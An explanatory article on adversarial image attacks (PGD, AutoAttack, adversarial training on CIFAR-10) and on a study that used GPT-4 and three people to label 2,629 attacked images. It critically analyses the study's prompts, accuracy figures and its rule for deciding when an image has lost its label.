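# GPT-4 as an image classifier on adversarial images: the effect of prompts and the comparison with human errors

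## Attacked images and chat models used as image classifiers

An adversarial image, or attacked image, is a picture altered by a small, computed change so that an image classifier mislabels it. The altered picture usually looks the same as the original to a person. Researchers have studied such images since 2013, mostly on neural networks that only classify pictures. More recently they have shown them to multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is one such model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and three people label 2,629 small pictures that a specialised network at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had mislabelled.

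*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that a network classified correctly until barely visible, computed changes made it misclassify them. Such changes made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label every photograph in a varied set "ostrich". Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, while much smaller computed changes reduced accuracy to zero.

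### The perturbation budget

A digital colour picture stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The perturbation budget is the most that an attacker may change each number. The experiments below usually use a budget of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, so an attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies separately to every colour value in the picture.

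*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes can fool a classifier. It starts with a simple classifier that multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The same budget per value therefore has a larger total effect on a larger picture. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 shifts the sum by about 96m, as much as changing 96 typical values from black to full brightness. Real networks are more complicated, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

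In general form, let x be the picture, y its correct label and f the classifier, with weights θ. The loss L is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on that picture. The most common version, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class: about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible within the budget:

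$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

Here δ is a list of changes, one for each colour value, and the expression on the right means that none of them may exceed 8/255 in either direction. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss, whereas ordinary training changes the weights to reduce it.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

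Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. Goodfellow and his co-authors took a single step: they worked out, for each colour value, which direction would raise the loss, and moved every value by the whole budget at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in small steps:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
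2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount, for instance 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than 8/255 from the original, put it back at the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

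If the random start moves the red value of 120 to 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes direction.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this method standard. The researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

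That turned out to be too hopeful, at least for PGD with its usual settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can nearly vanish when a network is very confident. When an attack fails for these reasons, the network seems more robust than it is. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that compares the score of the correct class with the scores of chosen wrong ones. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

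AutoAttack counts a network as failing on a picture if any of its four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks matters because a network can withstand one and fail against another. One defended network in Croce and Hein's tests correctly labelled 93.52% of unaltered pictures, 89.48% under the first attack, and none under the second. Across 49 networks from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in every case but one, and the gap was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

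The figure in question is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model labels correctly after the attack. A sample run by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for such results, shows how the counting goes. They took 50 pictures, of which the network labelled 46 correctly before any attack. The first attack flipped 19 of those, which left 27, and the second flipped one more, which left 26. Robust accuracy was therefore 52%, with the four pictures that the network got wrong from the start counting against it as well. (The run used only two of the four attacks, so the full set might have lowered the figure further.)

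Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a model with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack as the most robust network for one common test. The RobustBench leaderboard gives the same model 73.10%, because someone found a stronger attack on it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and a network that passes it may still fail against another attack.

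### CIFAR-10 and adversarial training

The common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures that each belong to one of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck). Researchers train networks on one part of the collection and test them on a separate 10,000 pictures. Networks can classify nearly all unaltered pictures correctly, but attacks reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard from 94.78% to 0.0%.

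The main defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, the developer attacks the network as it currently stands, then trains it on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. In the notation above, the developer looks for the weights that keep the loss low even after the attacker has raised it as far as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

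The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all pictures and labels. Mądry and his co-authors trained a CIFAR-10 network in this way. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Seven years later the Livermore team reached 93.68% on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack, using a much larger network and hundreds of millions of synthetic training pictures.

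The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks scored on average 7.6 points lower on them than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

With a robust accuracy of 73.71%, the network labeled 7,371 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly and 2,629 incorrectly. GPT-4 and the three people received the 2,629 mislabeled pictures, which were hard cases for a very robust network rather than a random sample of attacked images.

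### White-box and transferred attacks

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute a gradient. An attack that uses this full access to its target model is called a white-box attack. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the altered image on one model and then shows it to another. Transfer works because different networks tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their altered pictures also fooled networks with a different structure or different training pictures.

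It works less well than a direct attack, though, and how much less depends on where the pictures come from. Mądry and colleagues tested this on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using seven steps of PGD each time:

| Model on which they computed the attack | Accuracy of the tested network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| The tested network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy of it | 64.2% |
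| A copy trained only on unaltered pictures | 86.0% |

Pictures from the ordinary copy had almost no effect, while those from the separately trained copy did about 60% as much damage as the white-box attack. Goodfellow and his co-authors had found a related asymmetry on handwritten digits. Attacks computed on an adversarially trained network caused an error rate of 40.9% on an ordinary one, compared with 19.6% in the other direction. Both experiments suggest that attacks computed on robust networks transfer better to other networks, which matters for the Livermore pictures. But these networks were all small and closely related, so the findings may not apply to GPT-4, which is much larger and not closely related to them.

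OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so outside researchers cannot run PGD on it directly. The Livermore study tested it on transferred attacks, which are CIFAR-10 pictures made to fool another network. GPT-4's accuracy on them is therefore not robust accuracy as the leaderboard defines it. Bartoldson and colleagues caution that neither GPT-4 nor the people in the study were attacked directly, so the figures for both show how visible the correct class remained in the pictures.

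### How a chat model becomes a classifier

A conventional classifier outputs one score for each class in a fixed set, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten classes, so it assigns one of those ten to any image, even a picture of a teapot or a plain grey image.

A multimodal model has no such row. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, another component converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words, and the language model then writes a reply. The reply depends on both the picture and the text of the prompt.

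To get a label from a chat model, the researcher writes a prompt that lists the ten classes and asks for the one that fits. A short program searches the reply for a class name and compares it with the correct label. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets written instructions but no labelled examples. People can work from much the same instructions, which makes it convenient to compare them with the model. This was one of the Livermore team's reasons for choosing GPT-4.

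It also allows replies that a conventional classifier could not give, such as "kitten", "a cat or possibly a dog", or a statement that the picture is too blurry to tell. Someone has to decide whether "kitten" counts as "cat" and whether a refusal counts as an error, and the measured accuracy depends partly on those decisions.

### Two questions about the answers

Unlike a conventional classifier, a multimodal model takes a prompt, so the first question is whether the prompt's wording changes accuracy on attacked images. In many designs, the image encoder processes the picture before the prompt plays any part. If the attack has wiped out the evidence for the correct class at that stage, no wording will bring it back. If some of the evidence survives, a better prompt might help the language model use it. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4's design to predict the effect of the prompt,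 so researchers have to try different prompts on the same pictures and compare the accuracy.

The second question is whether the model fails on the same images as people. An adversarial image was originally meant to fool a machine but not a person. Perturbations of 8/255 on such tiny images do not always meet that definition, since the Livermore team found attacked images that people mislabelled too. If GPT-4 and people fail on the same images, the most likely cause is the images themselves, which may no longer show their original class. If they fail on different ones, GPT-4 has weaknesses that people do not share. Accuracy alone cannot separate these cases, because two classifiers that each get half the images right may fail on exactly the same images or on entirely different ones. Researchers therefore also measure error consistency, which is how often two classifiers are both right or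 both wrong on the same image, corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

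## GPT-4 on 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images: prompt and accuracy

GPT-4 was a small part of the Livermore study. Bartoldson and colleagues mainly wanted to know why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled just above 70%. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, then fitted curves to the results. The curves flattened out near 90% however much computing power they assumed. Either the curves were wrong, or some attacked pictures no longer showed the object named in their label, so a classifier could get them right only by luck. To check, three members of the team labelled the pictures that their best network had misclassified. Because the group was so small, they added GPT-4 as a fourth rater. They tried two prompts but gave a full result for only one.

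### The pictures

The network was a WideResNet-94-16, which has 366 million parameters and 94 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. The team ran AutoAttack on it with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and saved the original and attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the network then got wrong.

The attack caused 1,997 of these 2,629 errors. The network, which had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures, mislabelled the other 632 without any attack. AutoAttack normally works only on pictures that the network labels correctly, so the 632 may have reached GPT-4 unaltered. Bartoldson and colleagues describe all 2,629 as adversarial and don't discuss this possibility. If they used the normal procedure, almost a quarter of the attacked set consisted of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures that the network misclassified.

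### The prompt

The team used gpt-4-vision-preview, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images. Each request contained one text prompt and one image. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to 0, so the model picks the most likely next word each time and repeated runs should give nearly the same answers. Replies could run to 3,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a label needs.

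The prompt begins, "I will give you an image that contains one of 10 classes," and then lists the classes. It doesn't offer "none of these" or "I can't tell" as an answer, so GPT-4 had to guess even when the image didn't look like anything in particular. Forcing a choice suits a comparison with a conventional classifier.

Two of the ten class names in GPT-4's prompt come with a note. An automobile is "not truck or pickup truck", and a truck is "not pickup truck". Without these notes, a model might reasonably label a pickup as either. The three people were also told that automobiles include sedans and SUVs and that trucks include only big trucks. GPT-4's prompt didn't specify where SUVs belong. This probably made little difference, and any effect would have been limited to these two classes.

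The prompt continues with "Feel free to reason about the contents of the image", so GPT-4 could describe the image before naming a class or name one immediately. Bartoldson and colleagues do not report how often it did each, or whether the answers with reasoning were better. Its accuracy is therefore an average over an unknown mix of answers with and without reasoning.

The last two words of the reply had to be the class and a confidence level, separated by a comma. This makes the label easy to find after long reasoning and rules out answers like "kitten". GPT-4 may still have broken the format or declined to answer in some cases, but the team does not report how many. Since the reported accuracy is out of all 2,629 images, an unreadable reply presumably counted as an error.

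The team told GPT-4 to rate its confidence as "low" only if it had probably got the class wrong, and as "higher" otherwise. People were told to choose "low" when the label was very hard to work out. These ratings don't mean quite the same thing, because a person can find an image very hard to label and still think their answer is probably right. The team breaks down accuracy by confidence for the people but not for GPT-4, so there is no way to tell whether GPT-4's low-confidence answers were less accurate than its others.

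The prompt includes nothing about the attack, CIFAR-10, or the images being only 32 pixels across. The human participants knew all of this because they belonged to the research group, were familiar with CIFAR-10, and worked on a web page headed "Guess the perturbed image!" Bartoldson and colleagues do not report whether they enlarged the images before sending them to GPT-4, which could matter because the model usually receives much larger ones.

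### 1,160 correct answers

GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 pictures correctly, or 44.12%. Random guessing among ten classes would get about 263. If the pictures are a sample from a larger supply of similar ones, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4412 \times 0.5588}{2629}} \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9 percentage points either way, which gives a range from 42.2% to 46.0%. The margin covers only luck in which pictures ended up in the set. Another prompt or another version of GPT-4 could move the result by much more.

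The 632 pictures that may not have been attacked could also have affected the measured accuracy. If GPT-4 received them unaltered and classified 80% of them correctly, its accuracy on the 1,997 attacked pictures would be about 33%. If it classified only 40% of the 632 correctly, its accuracy on the attacked pictures would be about 45%.

The network's accuracy on the same 2,629 images is zero only because Bartoldson and colleagues chose images that it had misclassified. They warn against concluding that GPT-4 is more robust than the network. They conclude only that attacks computed on their network don't fully transfer to GPT-4.

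They also give a figure for the whole test set, 85.31%. To get it, they credit GPT-4 with every one of the 7,371 pictures that the network had labelled correctly under attack:

$$\frac{7371 + 1160}{10000} = 85.31\%$$

The team openly assumes that GPT-4 would label all 7,371 remaining pictures correctly, and this assumption contributes most of the 85.31% total. If GPT-4 got 95% of those pictures right, its overall accuracy would be 81.6%, and at 90% it would be 77.9%. If it got fewer than about 84% right, its overall accuracy would fall below the network's 73.71%. These pictures are the easier ones, since the network labeled them correctly even under attack, but they are still tiny and blurry, and a general model could easily mislabel some of them. The 85.31% is best read as the highest overall accuracy GPT-4 could have, given its 1,160 correct answers on the hard pictures.

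The reported human average of 90.46%, or 9,046 of 10,000 pictures, also includes assumed correct answers for the 7,371 pictures that people were never asked to label. Without these, people labelled 1,675 of 2,629 pictures correctly, or 63.7%, which is 19.6 percentage points higher than GPT-4. The gap in the headline figures is only 5.2 points because both include the 7,371 assumed answers, so the same difference of 515 pictures is divided by 10,000 instead of 2,629.

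### The selection effect and the missing clean score

The 2,629 images were harder than average even before the attack, so the 44% doesn't measure only the attack's effect on GPT-4. The network labelled 1,997 of the originals (76.0%) correctly, compared with 93.68% over the full test set. The people found some of the originals hard too. Bartoldson and colleagues report that average human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, which puts human accuracy on the clean images at about 89% if they mean percentage points, or 85% if they mean a proportional drop.

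| Who labelled the pictures | The 2,629, clean | The 2,629, attacked | All 10,000, clean | All 10,000, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Livermore network | 76.0% | 0% (by selection) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Three people, on average | about 85–89% | 63.7% | not reported | 90.46% (assumes 7,371 correct) |
| GPT-4 | not reported | 44.12% | not reported | 85.31% (assumes 7,371 correct) |

Selecting images that another model got wrong can lower GPT-4's accuracy even without an adversarial attack. *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) tested the same gpt-4-vision-preview on photographs with random noise added. The model got 87.4% right on a random sample from Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, but 79.0% when the test used only noisy pictures that CLIP, an older OpenAI model that matches images with captions, had mislabelled. On two other collections,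 accuracy fell from 97.2% to 70.7% and from 81.0% to 56.8%. Selecting pictures by CLIP's mistakes thus lowered GPT-4's accuracy by between 8 and 27 points. These photographs are larger and have a different kind of damage, so the numbers can't be applied to CIFAR-10, but selection probably also explains some of GPT-4's errors in the Livermore test.

Testing GPT-4 on the clean versions of the same 2,629 pictures would show how much the attack lowered its accuracy. If GPT-4 got 85% of the clean pictures right, the attack lowered its accuracy by about 41 points and transferred strongly from the network. If it got 50% right, the drop was only about 6 points, and most of the errors came from tiny, awkward pictures that it couldn't recognize even without the attack. The published result is consistent with both. Bartoldson and colleagues saved the clean versions and had the human participants label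 them, but they appear to report no GPT-4 score on them.

Even GPT-4's accuracy on the unattacked images would not show how much of any loss came from the attack's particular pattern. Changing every colour value by 8/255 makes a small picture slightly grainier whatever the pattern, and that alone might lower GPT-4's accuracy by a few points. Testing GPT-4 on the same pictures with random changes of the same size would separate the two effects.

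This suggests that GPT-4 would score higher than 44% on a random set of attacked pictures. But GPT-4 faced only transferred attacks, which biases the result in the other direction. An attacker who could optimise against GPT-4 itself would very likely push its accuracy lower on the same pictures. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so the 44% can't be corrected into an estimate of GPT-4's robust accuracy.

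### The warning prompt that the team dropped

Before settling on their prompt, Bartoldson and colleagues tried another one on a subset of the images. It told GPT-4 that an attacker might have altered some of the images and explained how this could affect how objects look. Performance improved by about 5%.

They say they left it out because the gain was marginal and the prompt was much more complicated, with details that the people had not explicitly received. The concern about details is understandable, since GPT-4 was meant to be a fourth rater working from roughly the same instructions. But the page told the people that the pictures had been attacked, so a one-line warning to GPT-4 would have made the conditions more alike. Only the explanation of how attacks change an object's appearance would have gone beyond what the people got in writing, and as members of a robustness research group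 they may have known that anyway.

Whether the gain was marginal depends on the purpose of the test. If "5%" means percentage points and the gain held for the whole set, GPT-4 would have labelled about 131 more pictures correctly, closing roughly a quarter of its gap with the people. The team acknowledges that trying many prompts could have shown more accurately which pictures had lost the information about their label. This also matters for their main result, because GPT-4's correct answers counted towards the decision that a picture was still fair to use.

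The team doesn't report the wording of the warning or the size of the subset. The "5%" rise could mean five percentage points, from 44.1% to 49.1%, or one twentieth, from 44.1% to 46.3%. The prompt combined a warning with an explanation, and either could have caused the rise. With only two prompts, it is also hard to tell whether the plain one was typical. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025), which tested multimodal models on unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures, first ran ten prompts and then picked one with about average accuracy. Doing the same on a few hundred of the Livermore pictures would have taken little effort.

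### How many pictures it takes to detect five points

The size of the subset is unknown, so the main doubt about the warning is whether it helped at all. A five-point rise on a small number of pictures can easily be luck. The following calculation uses the common standards of a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one.

Suppose first that each prompt gets its own random set of pictures. Let p₁ be the accuracy with the plain prompt and p₂ the accuracy with the warning. The number of pictures needed for each prompt is

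$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the two standards. The term in square brackets measures how much the accuracies vary by chance. With p₁ = 0.44 and p₂ = 0.49, that term is about 0.496 and the squared difference in the denominator is 0.0025. The formula then gives about 1,560 images per prompt, or more than 3,100 in total, which is more than the team had.

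It is more efficient to give both prompts the same pictures. A picture that is hopeless under either prompt, or easy under both, then tells the researcher nothing about the difference and adds no noise. Only the pictures on which the answer changes count. Let b be the share of pictures that GPT-4 gets wrong with the plain prompt and right with the warning, and c the share that go the other way. The gain is b − c, and the number of pictures needed is roughly

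$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(b + c)}{(b - c)^2}$$

where 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. For a gain of five points, everything depends on how many answers the new wording disturbs:

| Wrong answers that become right | Right answers that become wrong | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | about 220 |
| 10% | 5% | about 470 |
| 15% | 10% | about 780 |

A couple of hundred images would be enough to detect the effect of a warning that almost only helps, but several hundred are needed if the warning changes many of GPT-4's answers both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

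Suppose the subset had 100 pictures, with ten gains and five losses. If the warning made no difference, each of those fifteen changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. Fifteen fair coin tosses split ten to five or more unevenly about 30% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that the warning had an effect. With 1,000 pictures and the same shares, there would be 100 gains and 50 losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries.

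All 2,629 pictures would have been plenty to confirm a five-point gain under any of these patterns. If the 5% was a proportional rise, the gain is only about 2.2 points, and confirming it under the second pattern (three answers in twenty change) would take roughly 2,400 pictures, nearly all of the set. In that case, a trial on a subset could hardly have shown whether the gain was real, and dropping the warning would have been a judgement about convenience and fairness, made without good evidence of its effect.

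### Repeating the test today

RobustBench, the usual ranking, still lists the Livermore network first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. The second-placed model is a modified version of the same network. Its AutoAttack score was higher, but did not hold up under a stronger attack. The ranking may be less current than it looks, because according to Bunzel, all 98 robust networks in this part of it date from 2018 to 2024.

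At least one result from outside the leaderboard is higher. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network built on the same general design as language models, to 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered pictures. They compared it with the previous leader, at 71.07%, rather than with the Livermore network, which it beats by 1.26 points, or 126 test pictures. The record has therefore probably risen a little, though a model outside the leaderboard has not had the same public scrutiny as those on it. Repeating the GPT-4 test with this network would mean using the 2,503 pictures it gets wrong. Some of these would be different pictures, so GPT-4's accuracy on them would not be directly comparable with 44.12%.

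The version of GPT-4 is a bigger obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced on 6 June 2024 that access to gpt-4-vision-preview would end on 6 December 2024, and recommended GPT-4o instead. OpenAI also plans to shut down the 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 and recommends a GPT-6 model in their place.

The Livermore team released the code for training the networks and fitting the curves in *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (Bartoldson, 2024). It also put some of the attacked pictures into a public online quiz and offered to share more on request. With those pictures and their originals, a researcher could test a current model on both versions, with the plain prompt and with a warning. The accuracy of gpt-4-vision-preview on the original pictures will probably remain unknown unless the team measured it at the time and still has the results.

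## How GPT-4 and three people judged which attacked images had lost their label

In the Livermore study, Bartoldson and colleagues also used GPT-4's 1,160 correct answers as votes, alongside the answers of three people, on whether each of the 2,629 attacked pictures still showed the object named in its label. If an attack has turned a horse into something that everyone takes for a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has hardly made a mistake, and counting it as one makes the classifier look worse than it is. The team called such pictures invalid and counted 727 of them.

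### Three people, 5,258 pictures each

The three people, all members of the research group, worked at home or in the office over several days, using web pages that each held 100 images. For each image, they first saw the attacked version and picked one of the ten classes and a confidence level ("low" or "higher"). Then the clean version appeared and they did the same for it. Each person therefore labelled 5,258 pictures. They had no extensive training beforehand, but the team thought this mattered little because the ten classes were fairly distinct.

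Showing the attacked version first makes sense, because anyone who had just seen the clean picture of a horse would know the answer. But it meant that people had always seen the attacked version before they labelled the clean one. That first look may have helped them recognise the shape, or they may have stuck with a wrong answer such as "dog". Nobody labelled only the clean versions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

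As people went along, the web page also showed them how often they had been right on each version and how often they had agreed with the network. GPT-4 got no such feedback. After a thousand pictures, the people had had plenty of practice at spotting what the attack does.

The three people's accuracy fell by an average of 25% from clean to attacked pictures, and each person's fell by at least 21%. Each person labelled both versions of the same picture, so the difficulty of the originals cannot explain the fall. This comparison is better controlled than any the study reports for GPT-4.

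The 25% fall may understate the attack's effect. If the 632 pictures that the network mislabelled without any attack stayed unaltered, people saw the same picture twice in those cases, and the whole loss came from the other 1,997. If the 25% means percentage points, the average loss on those 1,997 would be about 33 points.

### The rule for a valid image

Bartoldson and colleagues rejected the simplest rule, which would call a picture invalid only if no judge labeled it correctly, because judges can be right by luck and people who reported low confidence were still often right. If four judges guessed at random among ten classes, at least one would be right for 34% of pictures.

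They asked for more. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. People with high confidence were usually right, so the team took a confident correct answer as a sign that the person really saw the object. GPT-4 could supply one of the two correct answers, but its own confidence rating counted for nothing, so it could never make a picture valid alone. Some made-up votes on an attacked picture of a horse show how this works:

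| Person A | Person B | Person C | GPT-4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse (low) | dog | deer | horse | valid |
| horse (higher) | dog | dog | dog | valid |
| horse (low) | dog | deer | dog | invalid |
| dog | dog | deer | horse | invalid |

By this rule, 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures were valid and 727 (27.65%) were invalid. One caption in the paper gives 27.87%, which must be a slip, since no whole number of pictures out of 2,629 rounds to that percentage.

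Luck can still get a picture through. With four random guessers, the chance of at least two correct answers is one minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

$$1 - 0.9^4 - 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.052$$

If the judges guessed at random, about 5% of completely blank pictures would pass the two-of-four test. If all 727 invalid pictures were blank, roughly 40 other blank pictures would have been counted as valid, which is too few to matter.

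But people rarely guess among all ten classes, because even a badly damaged picture usually looks more like an animal than a ship. If all four judges can tell that a picture shows either a cat or a dog and guess between the two, it passes 69% of the time. If they guess among three classes, it passes 41% of the time. The confidence test passes other pictures, because one person who chooses "higher" and happens to be right is enough, whatever the other judges answer. The rule can therefore easily pass pictures that have lost part of the evidence for their label. The paper doesn't set a standard for how much evidence a fair label needs, so it's unclear whether those pictures should count as invalid.

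### Deceptive and ambiguous images

Bartoldson and colleagues divide the invalid pictures into deceptive and ambiguous ones. For a deceptive picture, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. These make up 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 284. The rest are ambiguous. They show no object clearly, and people found them warped or hard to make out.

The paper's examples include a cat that the network labelled as a bird and a horse that it labelled as a dog. The clean versions of the deceptive examples are easy to recognise, but the attacked versions seem to have features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lack. The attack had added evidence for another class within a budget of 8/255.

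The 39% is too high to be a coincidence. If three people all mislabel a picture and choose at random among the nine wrong classes, the chance that at least two of them pick the network's wrong class is about 3%. People confuse cats with dogs far more often than with trucks, which alone would raise the chance above 3%. Even so, the network and the people probably responded to much the same thing in many of these pictures.

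GPT-4 played no part in defining "deceptive". The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer as the network and the people, such as "dog" for a horse. This would have been one of the most useful things to know about GPT-4, because choosing the same wrong class is stronger evidence of similar vision than just getting the same image wrong.

The same problem can arise in training. Adversarial training uses a weaker attack, ten steps of PGD, and the team applied it to one of the horses that had fooled people. The result looked to them like a dog, a horse or something in between. A picture like this with the label "horse" is misleading training data. The team suggests that developers could remove invalid pictures from training as well as from the benchmark, but it shows only this one example and doesn't estimate how common such pictures are.

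### The scores without the invalid images

The team then removed the 727 invalid pictures from the test set, which left 9,273. The network still had 7,371 correct answers, so its accuracy rose to 79.49%. The team again assumed that the people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right.

| | All 10,000 pictures | The 9,273 without invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
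| Network's correct pictures plus the average person's | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

The paper concludes that neural networks are closer to human performance than people had thought. This is true if the earlier standard was 100%, which was 26 points above the network's score. Most of the apparent progress comes from replacing that standard with a measured human score. Removing the invalid pictures doesn't narrow the gap between the network and people, because it raises both scores by about six points.

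The table also makes it possible to work out how the average person did on each group. On the valid pictures, accuracy was

$$\frac{0.9646 \times 9273 - 7371}{1902} \approx \frac{1574}{1902} \approx 83\%$$

The average person labelled 1,675 of the 2,629 pictures correctly, which leaves about 101 correct answers for the 727 invalid ones, or 14%.

The drop from 83% to 14% is not strong evidence that the invalid pictures had lost their label, because it is mostly a product of the rule, which used the people's correct answers to sort the pictures. Any picture that at least two of the three people labelled correctly counted as valid. An invalid picture therefore had at most one correct answer, and the people's average accuracy on that group could not have exceeded 33%, whatever the pictures looked like. A proper test would need new judges, who would probably do better than 14%.

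The three people each gave about 101 correct answers on the 727 invalid pictures, or roughly 304 in total. No invalid picture can have more than one of these correct answers, so exactly one person was right, with low confidence, about each of roughly 304 pictures, and nobody was right about the other 423. Random guessers put through the same two-of-four test would average at most 8% on the pictures that failed it. The three people scored 14%, which suggests that some of the invalid pictures still held a little evidence for the right class.

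Under the team's own rule, 727 of the 10,000 attacked pictures, or 7.27%, are invalid. The paper repeatedly puts the share at about 10%, and LLNL's own article about the study also says that the original label is no longer appropriate for 10% of the attacked data. That figure is the average person's error rate, which was 9.54%, or 954 pictures. About 328 of those errors, a third of the total, were on pictures that are valid under the team's rule. Other judges could label these pictures, so invalid images cannot explain the whole 10%.

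Some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. The average person also mislabelled some 300 to 400 of the clean versions, and some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise even when unaltered. The team applied its rule only to the attacked versions. Applying it to the people's answers on the clean versions too would have shown which pictures were already unclear.

The revised benchmark's list of 727 applies only to the Livermore network, because AutoAttack computes new pictures for each network it tests. A horse that looks like a dog after an attack on the Livermore network may still look like a horse after an attack on another. Ranking other networks fairly would require people to check the pictures made for each one, which is a lot of work. RobustBench still ranks the Livermore network by its unrevised score.

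### GPT-4 as both judge and subject

Bartoldson and colleagues chose GPT-4 as the fourth judge because it recognizes objects well, picks up small details in images and can follow nearly the same instructions as a person. Those are reasonable grounds for adding it as a judge, but they make it harder to use the results to assess GPT-4.

GPT-4's accuracy on the valid pictures partly reflects how they were chosen, because its correct answers helped decide which pictures were valid. When one person was right with low confidence and the other two were wrong, the picture was valid if GPT-4 was right and invalid if it was wrong. GPT-4 therefore could not be wrong on a valid picture in these cases.

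The paper doesn't give the number of pictures that GPT-4's vote decided in this way, but it can be roughly estimated from the 304 pictures that only one person got right and GPT-4 got wrong. If GPT-4 was right about as often on pictures that only one person got right as on the whole set (44%), its vote kept about 240 others from being counted as invalid. If it was right on only a quarter of them, which seems more likely for pictures this hard, the number is about 100. Without GPT-4, the number of invalid pictures might have been between 800 and 970 instead of 727.

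The circularity is limited because a wrong answer from GPT-4 never made a picture valid. GPT-4 got 1,469 pictures wrong, and only 727 pictures were invalid. Even if all 727 were among its errors, the other 742, just over half, were on valid pictures, where two people were right or one was right with high confidence. Someone could still see the evidence for the right class in those pictures, so lost labels cannot account for most of GPT-4's errors.

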